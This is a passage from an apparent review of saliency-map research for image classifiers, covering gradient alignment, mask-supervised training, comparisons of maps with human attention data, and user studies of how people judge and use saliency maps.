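For the ResNet-18, aligned gradients improved robustness nearly as much as adversarial training did, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images more. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points with the diffusion target and by 7 with adversarial training. The vision transformer's accuracy rose by 5 points with the diffusion target, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect, since transformers overfit easily on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, aligned gradients lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.4 to 55.9 per cent. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they lowered it from 82.6 to 74.8 per cent, while adversarial training lowered it to 55.0.

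Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust, which Ganz and colleagues take as evidence that the two properties go together. They judged alignment by eye, changing images to raise the probability of a target class and checking whether features of that class appeared.

It is less clear that resemblance to the object makes these networks robust. With one arbitrary image per class as the target, the ResNet-18 had 84 per cent of the robustness that it had with the diffusion target. Training gradients to point consistently in almost any direction might keep them from pointing in the erratic directions that an attacker exploits. A control that used a fixed random pattern for each class would help to test this. If the control also produced robustness, consistency would matter more than anything a person can see in the gradient. The vision transformer is some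 evidence that resemblance does matter, because the quality of the target made a large difference there.

### Training maps to fall on the object

A more direct approach is to give the network object outlines during training and penalise it when its saliency map falls outside them. RRR (2017) penalises input gradients outside the outline, XIL (2020) suppresses Grad-CAM scores there, and MEGL (2024) pulls the Grad-CAM map towards the outline.

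Chen and colleagues think these methods penalise everything outside the object too uniformly, and proposed a more selective one in 2026. At every tenth training step, their program divides each image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that keeps the class probability high when shown alone and lowers it when hidden. If the most influential region lies outside the object, a penalty reduces its influence. Another penalty applies to later regions outside the object that add to the score. The program skips images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

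The results on ImageNet-S are averaged over three runs. The pointing score uses the same method of finding regions for every network. Networks marked "Grad-CAM" used that method, except the vision transformer, which used a related one.

| Training | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: pointing | ResNet-101: accuracy | ResNet-101: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.791 | 0.870 | 0.703 | 0.863 |
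| RRR (input gradient) | 0.792 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 0.900 |
| XIL (Grad-CAM) | 0.701 | 0.910 | 0.727 | 0.920 |
| MEGL (Grad-CAM) | 0.708 | 0.913 | 0.727 | 0.897 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.794 | 0.877 | 0.731 | 0.883 |

For the vision transformer, the two methods with the highest pointing scores reduced accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. The new method did not reduce accuracy, but it raised the pointing score by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Every method improved the ResNet-101's accuracy. The effect of mask supervision on accuracy therefore varies, and it can be positive when the network was relying on unhelpful backgrounds.

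The clearest improvement came on the object photographs in *Saliency-Bench*, where the ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 41.2 to 55.9 per cent. Its pointing score with Grad-CAM, which Chen and colleagues had not used in training it, rose from 37.9 to 48.9 per cent. They also trained control networks with the same masks but no penalty on any map. For one control, they sometimes blanked out the background, and for another, they put the object on a background from a different picture. The controls reached 56.3 and 55.9 per cent on the same task, so the accuracy gain there required the masks but not a penalty on the maps. Averaged over both datasets and three networks, the new method reached 68.6 per cent, slightly above the controls' 67.6 and 67.4.

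### Why a trained map is weaker evidence

An ordinary network isn't trained to make its saliency map fall on the boat, so when the map does, its location is at least a clue about what the network uses. After training with masks, the map may fall on the boat because the network now relies on the boat, or because training reduced the penalty in some other way.

A penalty on gradients leaves an easy way out. Let $w$ be the amount of water in a picture, which is always either 0 or 1, and let $b$ be the visibility of the boat, from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's score for "boat" is

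$$S(w,b) = 3w^2 - 2w^3 + 0.1\,b$$

The slope with respect to $w$ is $6w - 6w^2$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. The gradient on every real picture is therefore (0, 0.1), and the saliency map lies entirely on the boat. But adding the water raises the score by 1, while adding the boat raises it by at most 0.1, so the network relies on water even though its penalty is zero.

Chen and colleagues' method would penalize this network, because it hides whole regions instead of measuring gradients. But its penalties apply to partly blanked images, so a network could learn to give low scores to backgrounds with a blank space in them and still use the background in intact photographs.

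The parameter-randomisation test does not rule out that a network was trained to produce a particular map. Anders and colleagues trained a network to show a "42" in its gradients. The "42" was a product of the learned weights, so randomising them should make it disappear. A map trained to show a boat would pass the test for the same reason. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, which may have been trained to produce that map. The same doubt applies to the networks of Ganz and colleagues, whose gradients were trained to match images of each class, and to networks trained on human importance maps.

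Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are less open to this objection, because neither sets a target for the map. If a robust network's gradient looks like a boat, the resemblance comes from learning to label altered images, so it is better evidence about the network. But a network whose gradient looks like a boat may still rely partly on the lake to label the image.

Testing a mask-trained network on altered pictures, such as boats on dry land and empty lakes, would settle whether it still uses the background. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on the original validation images, though they also tried random noise in a single run on *Saliency-Bench*. With noise, the ResNet-101 lost 10 percentage points of accuracy after training with their method and 28 after ordinary fine-tuning. But a network based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, lost 3.9 points with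 their method and only 0.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't show whether the networks had stopped using the background.

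## Comparing maps with the image regions people use

People don't need everything inside an object's outline to recognise it. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) report that people who mark the informative parts of photographs mostly choose parts of the face for animals. For other objects, they choose the part that makes the object usable, such as the blade of a shovel. They leave out most of the background and much of the object. In this section, perceptual alignment means that a saliency map agrees with a human importance map.

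### Marking, looking and hiding

ClickMe is a game in which a person paints over the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The painted parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner, the convolutional network VGG-16, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it. The collection covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs. An older version, Clicktionary, covers only 200, but both players are human, and Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable.

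People mark the regions they believe they use, and they may be wrong. ClickMe players may also adapt to their partner, VGG-16. If it recognised boats by the water, for example, painting the water would help players win.

Eye tracking doesn't depend on people's beliefs. A camera records fixations, the points where the eyes pause, and researchers blur these into a heatmap in which longer pauses usually count for more. But gaze is biased. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) lists several biases that psychologists have established, including a pull towards the centre of the picture, faces, living things and small, detailed objects. People also see the area around the point they look at. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, found that people looking at faces mostly fixate the nose and the area around the eyes. They suggest that this is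 a convenient position for taking in the whole face. If so, a fixation on the nose is weak evidence that the nose itself matters.

The most direct method is to hide part of a picture and test whether people still recognise the object. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people the Clicktionary photographs, half of which contain animals, with between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels revealed against visual noise. Participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in total to press a button for "animal" or "not animal". Each person saw only one version of a photograph, so nobody could fill in the missing parts from memory.

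Hiding parts of an image can also miss regions that matter. If the head and the tail are each enough to identify a dog, hiding only one changes nothing, although people use both. The result also depends on the task, since telling an animal from a shovel in half a second takes less detail than telling two breeds apart.

### Scores for comparing a map with people

Suppose researchers divide a photograph of a bird into five regions. For each region, they record the share of people's marks or viewing time and the classifier's score from the saliency map.

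| Region | Human record | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Body | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Tail | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Branch | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Sky | 0.08 | 0.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the regions. The human order is head, body, tail, branch, sky, and the map's order is body, head, branch, tail, sky. Four regions are one place apart and the sky is in the same place, so the squared differences $d_i^2$ add up to 4. With $n = 5$ regions,

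$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks, is 0.57 here because the body's score in the map is twice the head's.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) needs individual fixations. It rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the map's values at the points where people looked. If one fixation falls on the head and one on the body, the NSS is 1.0, meaning that the values at those points average one standard deviation above the map's mean. A random map would score about 0.

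The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a location people fixated has a higher map value than one nobody fixated, so a random map would score about 0.5. The AUC here is 1, the maximum, because the head and the body both score above the other three regions. The map ranks those two in the wrong order, but this doesn't affect the AUC.

Divergence scores measure how differently two maps divide a total of one among the image regions. Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. Jensen–Shannon similarity, which Stefani and colleagues use, runs from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. The example map scores 0.90, but a flat map, with 0.2 in every region, scores 0.94 even though it contains no information about the bird or the classifier. A high similarity can therefore mean very little when the human record is spread out.

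### The human ceiling and the centre map

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so we can't expect a saliency map to agree perfectly with them. Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players into two random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' maps. The average rank correlation was 0.66. They then divided every network's correlation by this number, so a score of 1 means that a network agrees with people as well as two groups of people agree with each other. An ideal saliency map could score above 1, because the average map of all the players is less noisy than that of either half.

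One baseline is the average of all ClickMe maps, which record the regions people mark. This average is the same for every picture and classifier, and it is brightest in the centre because objects tend to be near the middle of photographs. Fel and colleagues found that the saliency maps of only 42 of the 84 networks they tested agreed with individual ClickMe maps better than this average did.

### More accurate networks agree less

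The 84 networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks trained for robustness. Fel and colleagues used the input gradient as the saliency map because they could apply it to every network without choosing settings. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people, with a normalised score of 0.38, or about 0.25 before dividing by the ceiling. Agreement fell among the more accurate networks. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8 per cent, but its agreement was only 0.22, the same as BagNet33, which labelled 63 per cent of images correctly.

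One possible explanation is that the gradients of newer networks are noisier or blockier. A rank correlation over pixels depends on the order of every pixel, including those in the background, so pixel-level noise lowers it even when the right regions have the highest totals. Comparing the maps again at a much lower resolution would test this, because it would average out most of that noise.

The experiment with partly revealed animals is better evidence because it compares people's answers with a network's without using a saliency map. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off there, so at least part of the disagreement seems to come from the classifiers rather than the maps. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a piece of an animal on a background of noise is also unlike anything in the networks' training data.

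Three years later, some of the same researchers found the same pattern in a larger set of networks (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed best with the human maps from ClickMe, explaining about half of their variance. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The researchers attribute the drop to features such as background textures, watermarks and labels, which help networks but matter less to people.

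Half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, far above DenseNet121's 0.38. But Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients, and adversarial training itself makes gradients less noisy, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner maps rather than a change in the classifiers. To support their case that the classifiers changed, they also used the networks' internal units to predict the recorded responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, to pictures. Predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent and then became worse. This comparison needs no saliency map, but it concerns how networks represent pictures and doesn't show which regions they use.

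### Training with human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(h))\big)^+ \Big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the ClickMe map. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the loss compares their broad layout as well as their detail. The function $z$ gives each map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign keeps only the above-average parts, so the loss does not penalize how the network orders the unimportant background.

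They trained a VGG-16, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer this way. All four became more accurate than the same networks trained only to classify, and agreed with ClickMe better than any other network in the comparison, so higher accuracy doesn't have to mean lower agreement. As with networks trained on object masks, though, a map that has been a training target is weaker evidence about what the network uses. Changes that training hadn't targeted partly offset this weakness. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks predicted the monkeys' neural responses significantly better and responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way.

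A network may also become more aligned without seeing any human data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared training a network to label images (discriminative) with training it to judge how probable an image is (generative). They used a joint energy-based model, in which the same class scores do both jobs. Softmax gives the class probabilities as usual, while the quantity

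$$\log \sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$$

rises with the probability of the image itself. A number $\alpha$ sets the mix, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks of the same design on ImageNet, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 each time, and ran the comparison with two random seeds.

Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. In the example maps, the scores are scattered at $\alpha = 0$, concentrate at 0.3 on the regions people mark, and spread out again as $\alpha$ increases. In five other comparisons with people, such as judgements of glossiness and of similarity between pictures, the best mix was also between the extremes, with $\alpha$ as high as 0.8.

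The networks share the same architecture and data, so the differences should come from the training. But the maps put the purely discriminative network at a disadvantage. The paper computes them from the gradient of the image's energy, which depends on the scores of all classes together. Purely discriminative training leaves that energy undetermined, because adding the same function of the image to every class score changes no prediction. Using the gradient of one class score instead would disadvantage the network at the other end of the range, which never learned the labels. Comparing the peak at 0.3 with other mixed networks is therefore more informative than comparing it with the two extremes.

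These networks also work on images compressed by an autoencoder, and the researchers use its decoder to convert the map back to pixels. The decoder could add structure to every map, but all 11 networks use the same one, so it affects their general level of agreement more than the position of the peak.

### A transformer tuned on fixations

Knights trained only the self-attention weights of Google's vision transformer ViT-B/16. These weights control how image patches exchange information. The training target was SALICON, a collection of human attention maps for everyday photographs. SALICON approximates gaze by recording how people move a mouse over a blurred picture that sharpens around the cursor.

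The most useful part of the design is the control, a transformer tuned on the same human maps after Knights had shuffled them between photographs. The control could learn that people look at the centre, but not that they look at the dog in a particular picture. The transformer tuned on the unshuffled maps matched people significantly better than both the control and the original transformer on all five scores, including Pearson correlation, NSS and AUC, so the improvement isn't just a bias towards the centre.

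Knights also measured three habits of human attention. The first two rows of the table give the difference in average attention between two kinds of object. The last row gives the spread of attention in bits, where a lower number means more concentrated.

| Habit | People | Original | Shuffled control | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living minus non-living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
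| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Every change is toward the human values, but most are small. Tuning closed about a seventh of the gap between the original transformer and people for living things, and a tenth of the gap in spread. With thousands of images, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

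The tuned transformer was as accurate as the original. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the results were 222 times as likely if the two were equally accurate as if they differed, and Knights found similar support for equal accuracy on distorted and unusual photographs. Knights considers this a benefit, since the maps became more human-like with no loss of accuracy. But since the labels also barely changed, either the transformer may be using different regions equally well, or the maps, which come from attention rollout, may show little of what the labels depend on. Hiding the newly highlighted regions would tell these possibilities apart.

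When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM as the map, the Pearson correlation with people fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Knights's conclusion that transformers are uniquely suited to such tuning seems too strong, because Fel and colleagues improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50 by training it on human maps. Knights's procedure lowered the agreement it was meant to raise, so the training probably failed, and the result is weak evidence of what convolutional networks can learn.

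### Gaze and three kinds of network

Stefani and colleagues compared human gaze with a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Vision Mamba network, which reads the image patches in sequence and carries a summary from one to the next. They trained the networks only on labels, so any agreement with gaze arose without being a target. The gaze data came from three different tasks:

- **Birds:** 25 people without special knowledge of birds studied the differences between two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a single photograph.
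- **Chest X-rays:** One radiologist read 1,083 images without the patients' histories.
- **Faces:** 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs of happy, sad and neutral faces for three seconds each.

These are the average scores on test images. The "frozen" transformer kept almost all of its original weights, while the other was fully retrained for the task.

| Network and map | Birds: Pearson | Faces: Pearson | X-rays: Pearson | X-rays: Jensen–Shannon |
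|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Transformer, relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Frozen transformer, relevance propagation | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps by testing their effect on the output instead of using gradients. The three ResNet-50 rows are for the same network, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.35 on X-rays is due entirely to the map method.

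The differences between architectures are harder to explain, because each kind of network has its own map method. Grad-CAM and related methods produce soft blobs on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, while the transformer's maps have 28 by 28. Blurred gaze heatmaps are also soft blobs, so some of the ResNet-50's lead may come from the shape of its maps. The tables also give no scores for a centre-only map, so it is unclear how much of a correlation of 0.7 a central blob would have achieved. This matters most for the faces, which fill the middle of the picture.

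The choice of score matters for the Mamba network on X-rays, where its map has the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity in the table but no correlation with gaze. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map covers the right region but has the wrong intensities. A simpler explanation is that the map and the radiologist's gaze are both spread over much of the image, like the flat map of the bird. Scoring a flat map on the same X-rays would test this.

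The same problem affects their finding that freezing the transformer improves its agreement with the radiologist. The similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent. The two transformers use the same map method, so the difference probably comes from the networks, but the drop in correlation contradicts the claim that agreement improved.

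Some of the disagreement may come from how the human data were collected. The networks had to recognise an emotion, but the people looking at faces had no task. Stefani and colleagues observe that the ResNet-50's maps emphasise the mouth and cheeks, whereas people look at the nose and eyes. People might have looked at the mouth more if they had been asked to name the emotion. The X-ray data come from only one radiologist, so a human ceiling can't be calculated, and a low score could partly reflect that person's reading habits.

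### Hiding the mapped parts of faces

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) tested whether the regions a network depends on are also regions people need. Their method occludes parts of each face, transfers the results to a standard frontal face so that the eyes always land in the same place, and averages them over many faces. It can also project the average back onto any photograph.

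For their survey, John and colleagues used 12 photographs for judging expression and 12 for judging gender. They made four versions of each, darkening the regions marked by their own canonical maps, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM, for a total of 96 pictures. Participants chose between happy and sad, or between male and female. The number of participants is 154 in the paper's text but 143 in a caption. Participants made the most mistakes when the canonical maps were used to darken the photographs, so John and colleagues conclude that these maps best identify the parts of a face that people rely on.

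The ranking compares the four methods only with one another. All 96 pictures were darkened, so the survey did not measure how often people misjudge intact faces. It also had no faces with an arbitrary region of the same size hidden. Participants judged each of the 24 faces in four versions, so they could have remembered a face from a version that showed more of it.

Even if people and the network used exactly the same regions, they might use different features within them. The gender network relied mainly on the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues suspected that it had learned to detect make-up, because its training photographs showed celebrities. They tested it on a few photographs of men with and without eye make-up, and its confidence in "male" dropped every time the men wore it. People may use the same part of the face for other features, such as the shape of the brow.

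### Finding the source of a disagreement

Researchers can separate the three possible sources by hiding regions from both the classifier and people. Suppose a saliency map marks the lake and the human record marks the boat's sail. Researchers would hide equal-sized regions of the lake and the sail, one at a time, and measure how much the classifier's score falls and how often people fail to recognise the boat in each case.

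Suppose a saliency map highlights the lake in a photo of a sailboat, while people mark the sail. If the classifier's score falls when the lake is hidden but not when the sail is hidden, the map is right and the classifier uses a different region than people do. If the score falls only when the sail is hidden, the map highlights the wrong region. If people recognise the boat just as well without the sail, the record of what they use may be wrong, although they may also have used the hull instead. Hiding the sail and hull together would test for that.

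John and colleagues made half of these measurements, since they also darkened the mapped regions for the networks and recorded the drop in confidence. They did not hide regions that people had marked. Fel and colleagues instead revealed human-marked regions to people and networks. A study that did both on the same photographs would also need two controls, a central region and a random one, because hiding the middle of a photograph often hides the object, regardless of what the map or the people had marked.

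## Asking people to judge the maps

Researchers can show people the saliency maps and ask about them directly, instead of recording which parts of a photograph people use. In that case, perceptual alignment means that people judge the map to match the object. Their answers depend on the question and on how the researchers draw the map.

### Three kinds of question

Imagine two maps of the sailing boat, both for the classifier that recognises boats by the water. Map A is bright on the boat, and map B is bright on the lake.

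If researchers ask which map better shows the boat, nearly everyone will choose A. People find such comparisons easy, and their choices can reveal small differences, as in the study of digit maps by Bordt and colleagues. But a comparison only ranks the maps, so both could still be poor.

If researchers ask people how well a single map fits an object, such as a boat, a low rating can show that the map is poor regardless of how good other maps are. However, people use rating scales differently. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises detailed ratings because opinions differ widely when people have to put numbers on vague ideas.

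If researchers ask people to predict whether the classifier will recognise a boat on a trailer, map B is more useful than map A because it suggests that the classifier needs water. People who trusted map A because it lies on the boat would make a mistake that *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias. Researchers can check people's predictions against the classifier's output, which they can't do with preferences or ratings of fit.

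A score on a prediction task doesn't prove that a map is faithful or unfaithful. A map could contain a hidden code for the predicted label, and people who learned the code would predict perfectly without understanding the classifier. People may also score poorly with a faithful map because they misread it or because the test is too crude. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) points out that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions reward lucky guesses and miss people's second choices, which may explain some null results. In its own experiment, people divided their belief among several labels.

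### How the display changes judgements of fit

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how the way a map is drawn affects whether people think it fits. They gave participants three criteria:

- The salient regions cover most of the object.
- The salient regions lie mostly on the object and not elsewhere.
- The salient regions cover the object's most characteristic parts.

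The 90 participants judged Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 for 60 photographs each. A third of them saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks, which show every pixel above a threshold in the same way. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different ranges of values and selected all the versions that fitted the object, or none. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues had shown one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended on the order.

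When a map overlapped poorly with the object, it made little difference whether people saw it as a heatmap, a contour or a mask. With better overlap, people accepted more of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks. Raising the intersection-over-union by 0.1 added about 0.8 accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps and 0.9 for contours, but only 0.4 for masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks. The masks split the bear into two pieces, but in the heatmaps a darker band joined the pieces.

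People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than too little, accepting an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when a map overestimated the object and 2.4 when it underestimated it. Intersection-over-union can give both kinds of error the same score. Suppose an object has 100 pixels. A map that selects 80 of them and 320 background pixels scores 80/420, or 0.19. A map that selects 20 of them and 5 background pixels scores 20/105, also 0.19. Going by these averages, people would probably prefer the larger selection.

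The type of display mattered most for maps that overestimated the object. On average, participants accepted 4.2 of nine contour versions and 3.9 heatmaps, but only 2.6 masks. They also preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the visible area, for these maps and lower thresholds for maps that underestimated the object. Using one threshold for every map may therefore favour one saliency method over another.

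Zhao and colleagues chose maps whose fit to the object was uncertain, so these effects would be smaller for maps that clearly match or miss it. They kept the colour scale fixed and always put the map beside the photograph, so the study doesn't show how much changing the colours or overlaying the map would matter.

### Comparing methods that researchers draw differently

Papers often show Grad-CAM as a coloured heatmap over the photograph and the input gradient as grey dots on black. If people prefer the Grad-CAM picture, the reason could be the region it highlights, its smoothness, its colours or the photograph visible underneath.

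Even with the same colours, scaling can change how people judge a map. Suppose most of the object's pixels in a gradient map have a value of 0.2, and one stray pixel has a value of 1. The object appears at a fifth of full brightness if the colour scale runs up to 1, but at full brightness if the scale stops at 0.2. The pixel values are the same in both pictures, but people may accept only the brighter one as matching the object.

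A fair comparison uses the same colours, scaling rule, treatment of negative scores and position for every map. How to handle resolution is less clear, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the method. Researchers could compare the maps at their original resolution, then again after averaging the gradient map down to Grad-CAM's grid. If people preferred one map only in the first comparison, the gradient map's fine grain probably caused the preference, rather than the location of its scores.

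### Using maps to check a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise to accept or reject the labels a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. Each person worked with one kind of explanation and answered 30 test questions. The test set included correctly labelled, misclassified and adversarial photographs.

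One heatmap was a control that didn't use the classifier. It came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. Extremal Perturbation, another of the methods, searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
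| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object finder (no classifier) | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. For dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people shown no explanation.

Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in ImageNet. A program that accepts or rejects labels by their confidence alone was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, 4 points above the program, and people who also saw a heatmap were 6 to 8 points above it. The object finder's heatmaps were among those that produced this gain, so at least some of the benefit may have come from pointing out the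 object, which requires no information about the classifier.

A map's location score was at best weakly related to how useful it was. The correlation between intersection-over-union and people's accuracy was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the other combinations of method and dataset showed almost no relation. Nguyen and colleagues left the noisiest maps, the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, out of the study because people in a pilot found them too noisy to use.

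Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a label's explanation and said whether they believed the classifier was right. In another, they saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes. They had to pick the map of the correct class and, separately, the map of the class that the network had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that people would have to rely on the maps. These are the percentages for Grad-CAM:

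| Participants' answer | Birds: network right | Birds: network wrong | ImageNet: network right | ImageNet: network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the network | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the network's choice | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants still believed it about two-thirds of the time. If half of its labels were wrong, participants would have judged correctly whether it was right only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When they had four maps to choose from, guessing would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time. For birds the network got wrong, participants identified the network's choice 53.6 per cent of the time but the correct class only 26.4 per cent. The maps apparently helped people see which class the network favoured, but not whether it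 was right.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how strongly people believed the label.

### Using maps to predict the classifier

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) asked 50 people to tell from saliency maps which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted a network's output more accurately when they saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, but they were still right only 60.7 per cent of the time.

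Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for a larger test and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times. Hiding the maps during the test meant people had to learn a rule instead of reading the answer off the map.

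In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. In the table, a score of 1 means that people who had seen maps predicted as accurately as people who hadn't, and 1.2 means that their accuracy was 20 per cent higher in relative terms.

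| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control (no classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in the last round from 62.9 to 84.1 per cent. People needed to learn that the classifier relied on the background, so a map that covered the animal would have looked better but given them the wrong rule. The control map, which came from a formula for what catches the eye, didn't help, so the benefit of the other maps didn't come only from having something extra to look at.

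The input gradient was one of the best maps for leaves, although people often find gradient maps noisy. Colin and colleagues expected useful clues to be in details such as veins and leaf edges, which a coarse Grad-CAM blob can't show. But each group had only about 30 people, so small differences between methods in the table mean little.

No map helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the highlighted parts of the two species look too similar. A map may show that the classifier uses the ears, but not whether their length, shape or colour matters. Maps were indeed less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike, as measured by LPIPS. Faithfulness, measured by deleting pixels, didn't predict usefulness. These correlations come from just three tasks, so they are suggestive at best.

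### Whether liking a map goes with using it well

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Some found benefits, but many found no effect or even harm. Benefits were more common when people had to understand the classifier than when they had to interpret the picture. The choice of saliency method made little difference. Müller didn't exclude studies for small samples or weak designs, so some may have found no effect because the test was weak, not because the maps were useless.

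Müller also notes that people who see saliency maps often report more trust but perform no better. Although the maps had barely helped them spot errors, participants in HIVE said they would give up explanations only for a classifier that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combined adversarial training with a layer that smooths the network's internal features. The 65 participants in its study judged the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. But the network that produced these maps labelled 80.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent for an ordinary network. People's trust in a map is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the network's labels are.

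In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and understanding for features inside vision transformers. They analysed answers from 377 people, who studied example images and heatmaps of a feature and then described it or clicked where it would appear in a new photograph. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but they scored lower at locating its features than those of the other five networks. The study tested single features, not maps of a whole decision, but it is another reason not to treat confidence as evidence of understanding.

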